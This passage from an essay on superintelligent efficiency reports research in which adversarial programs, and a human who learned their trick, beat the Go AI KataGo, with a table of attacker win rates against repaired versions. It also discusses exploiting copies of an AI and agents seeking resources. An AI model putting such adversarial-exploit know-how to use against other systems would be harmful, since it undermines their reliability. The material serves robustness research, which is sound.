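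People can also carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. According to the reply to Christiano, an AI can't play superhuman chess unless it is efficient at chess. The Go results are strong evidence against the equivalent claim for Go.

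Repairing the weakness has proved difficult. KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from positions that occur during the attack, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But researchers could then train a new attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and a defence of their own, in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. These are the results of attackers trained against each version:

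| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Repaired, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Repaired, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Repaired, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Repaired, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The repairs helped somewhat, but each version still lost many games to variants of the same trick. Human players find these variants similar and about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found a different trick that beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when that version examined 512 positions per move. A program built on another type of neural network was vulnerable too, so they suspect the cause is how these programs train. A program that practises only against itself may rarely reach the positions that would expose its mistake.

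The repairs probably protect KataGo better against people than against other programs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, has a game in which Pelrine beats the December 2023 version, but KataGo examined only one position per move in that game. The attack is hard for people to learn and requires more precision when KataGo searches further.

A superintelligence might not share KataGo's weakness. KataGo doesn't learn from a loss, but a superintelligence could investigate how a strange trick had beaten it. The attackers could also practise against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, which opponents of a superintelligence might not be able to do. If people or rival AI systems could practise on a copy of a superintelligence, though, the original would get no warning, and its first sign of a weakness might be a serious defeat.

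### Predictions that need weaker assumptions

The paperclip inference can hold even if the system isn't perfectly efficient. Suppose the system misses a better plan in 10 of every 1,000 decisions, and a human reviewer notices 5 of these misses. The reviewer also wrongly thinks there is a better plan in 99 of the other 990 decisions. The reviewer then objects 104 times and is right 5 times, so when the reviewer objects, there is about a 95% chance that the system is right.

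The share of objections that are correct rises quickly as the system gets worse. If it misses a better plan in 200 of the 1,000 decisions, the reviewer is right in 100 of 180 objections, or 56%. One commenter on the Arbital entry estimated that when Google Maps directions look stupid, they really are stupid about 40% of the time. How far to trust the inference depends on how often the system misses a better plan compared with how often people wrongly think it has.

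An opponent who could try all 104 objections on a copy of the system would find the 5 that work and could use them repeatedly. A system can therefore be exploitable even if it rarely makes a mistake that a reviewer can see. Visible mistakes will be rare if the system is much better than the reviewer at the work in question, but preventing exploitation requires it to have almost no weaknesses that a determined search could find.

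Predicting what resources an agent will seek requires fewer assumptions than predicting its methods. Matter and energy are useful whether the agent surrounds the Sun, takes it apart or saves its resources for later, so an ambitious agent will probably want them. Predicting that it would wait a trillion years to use them also requires getting the physics right.

Vinding, in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, similarly distinguishes technology from values. He conjectures that very advanced civilisations may end up with much the same technology, because they all face the same physical limits, but that their goals and institutions could still differ greatly. If he is right, engineers might be able to estimate how much computation a superintelligence could get from a kilogram of matter long before anyone could say what it would use the computation for.
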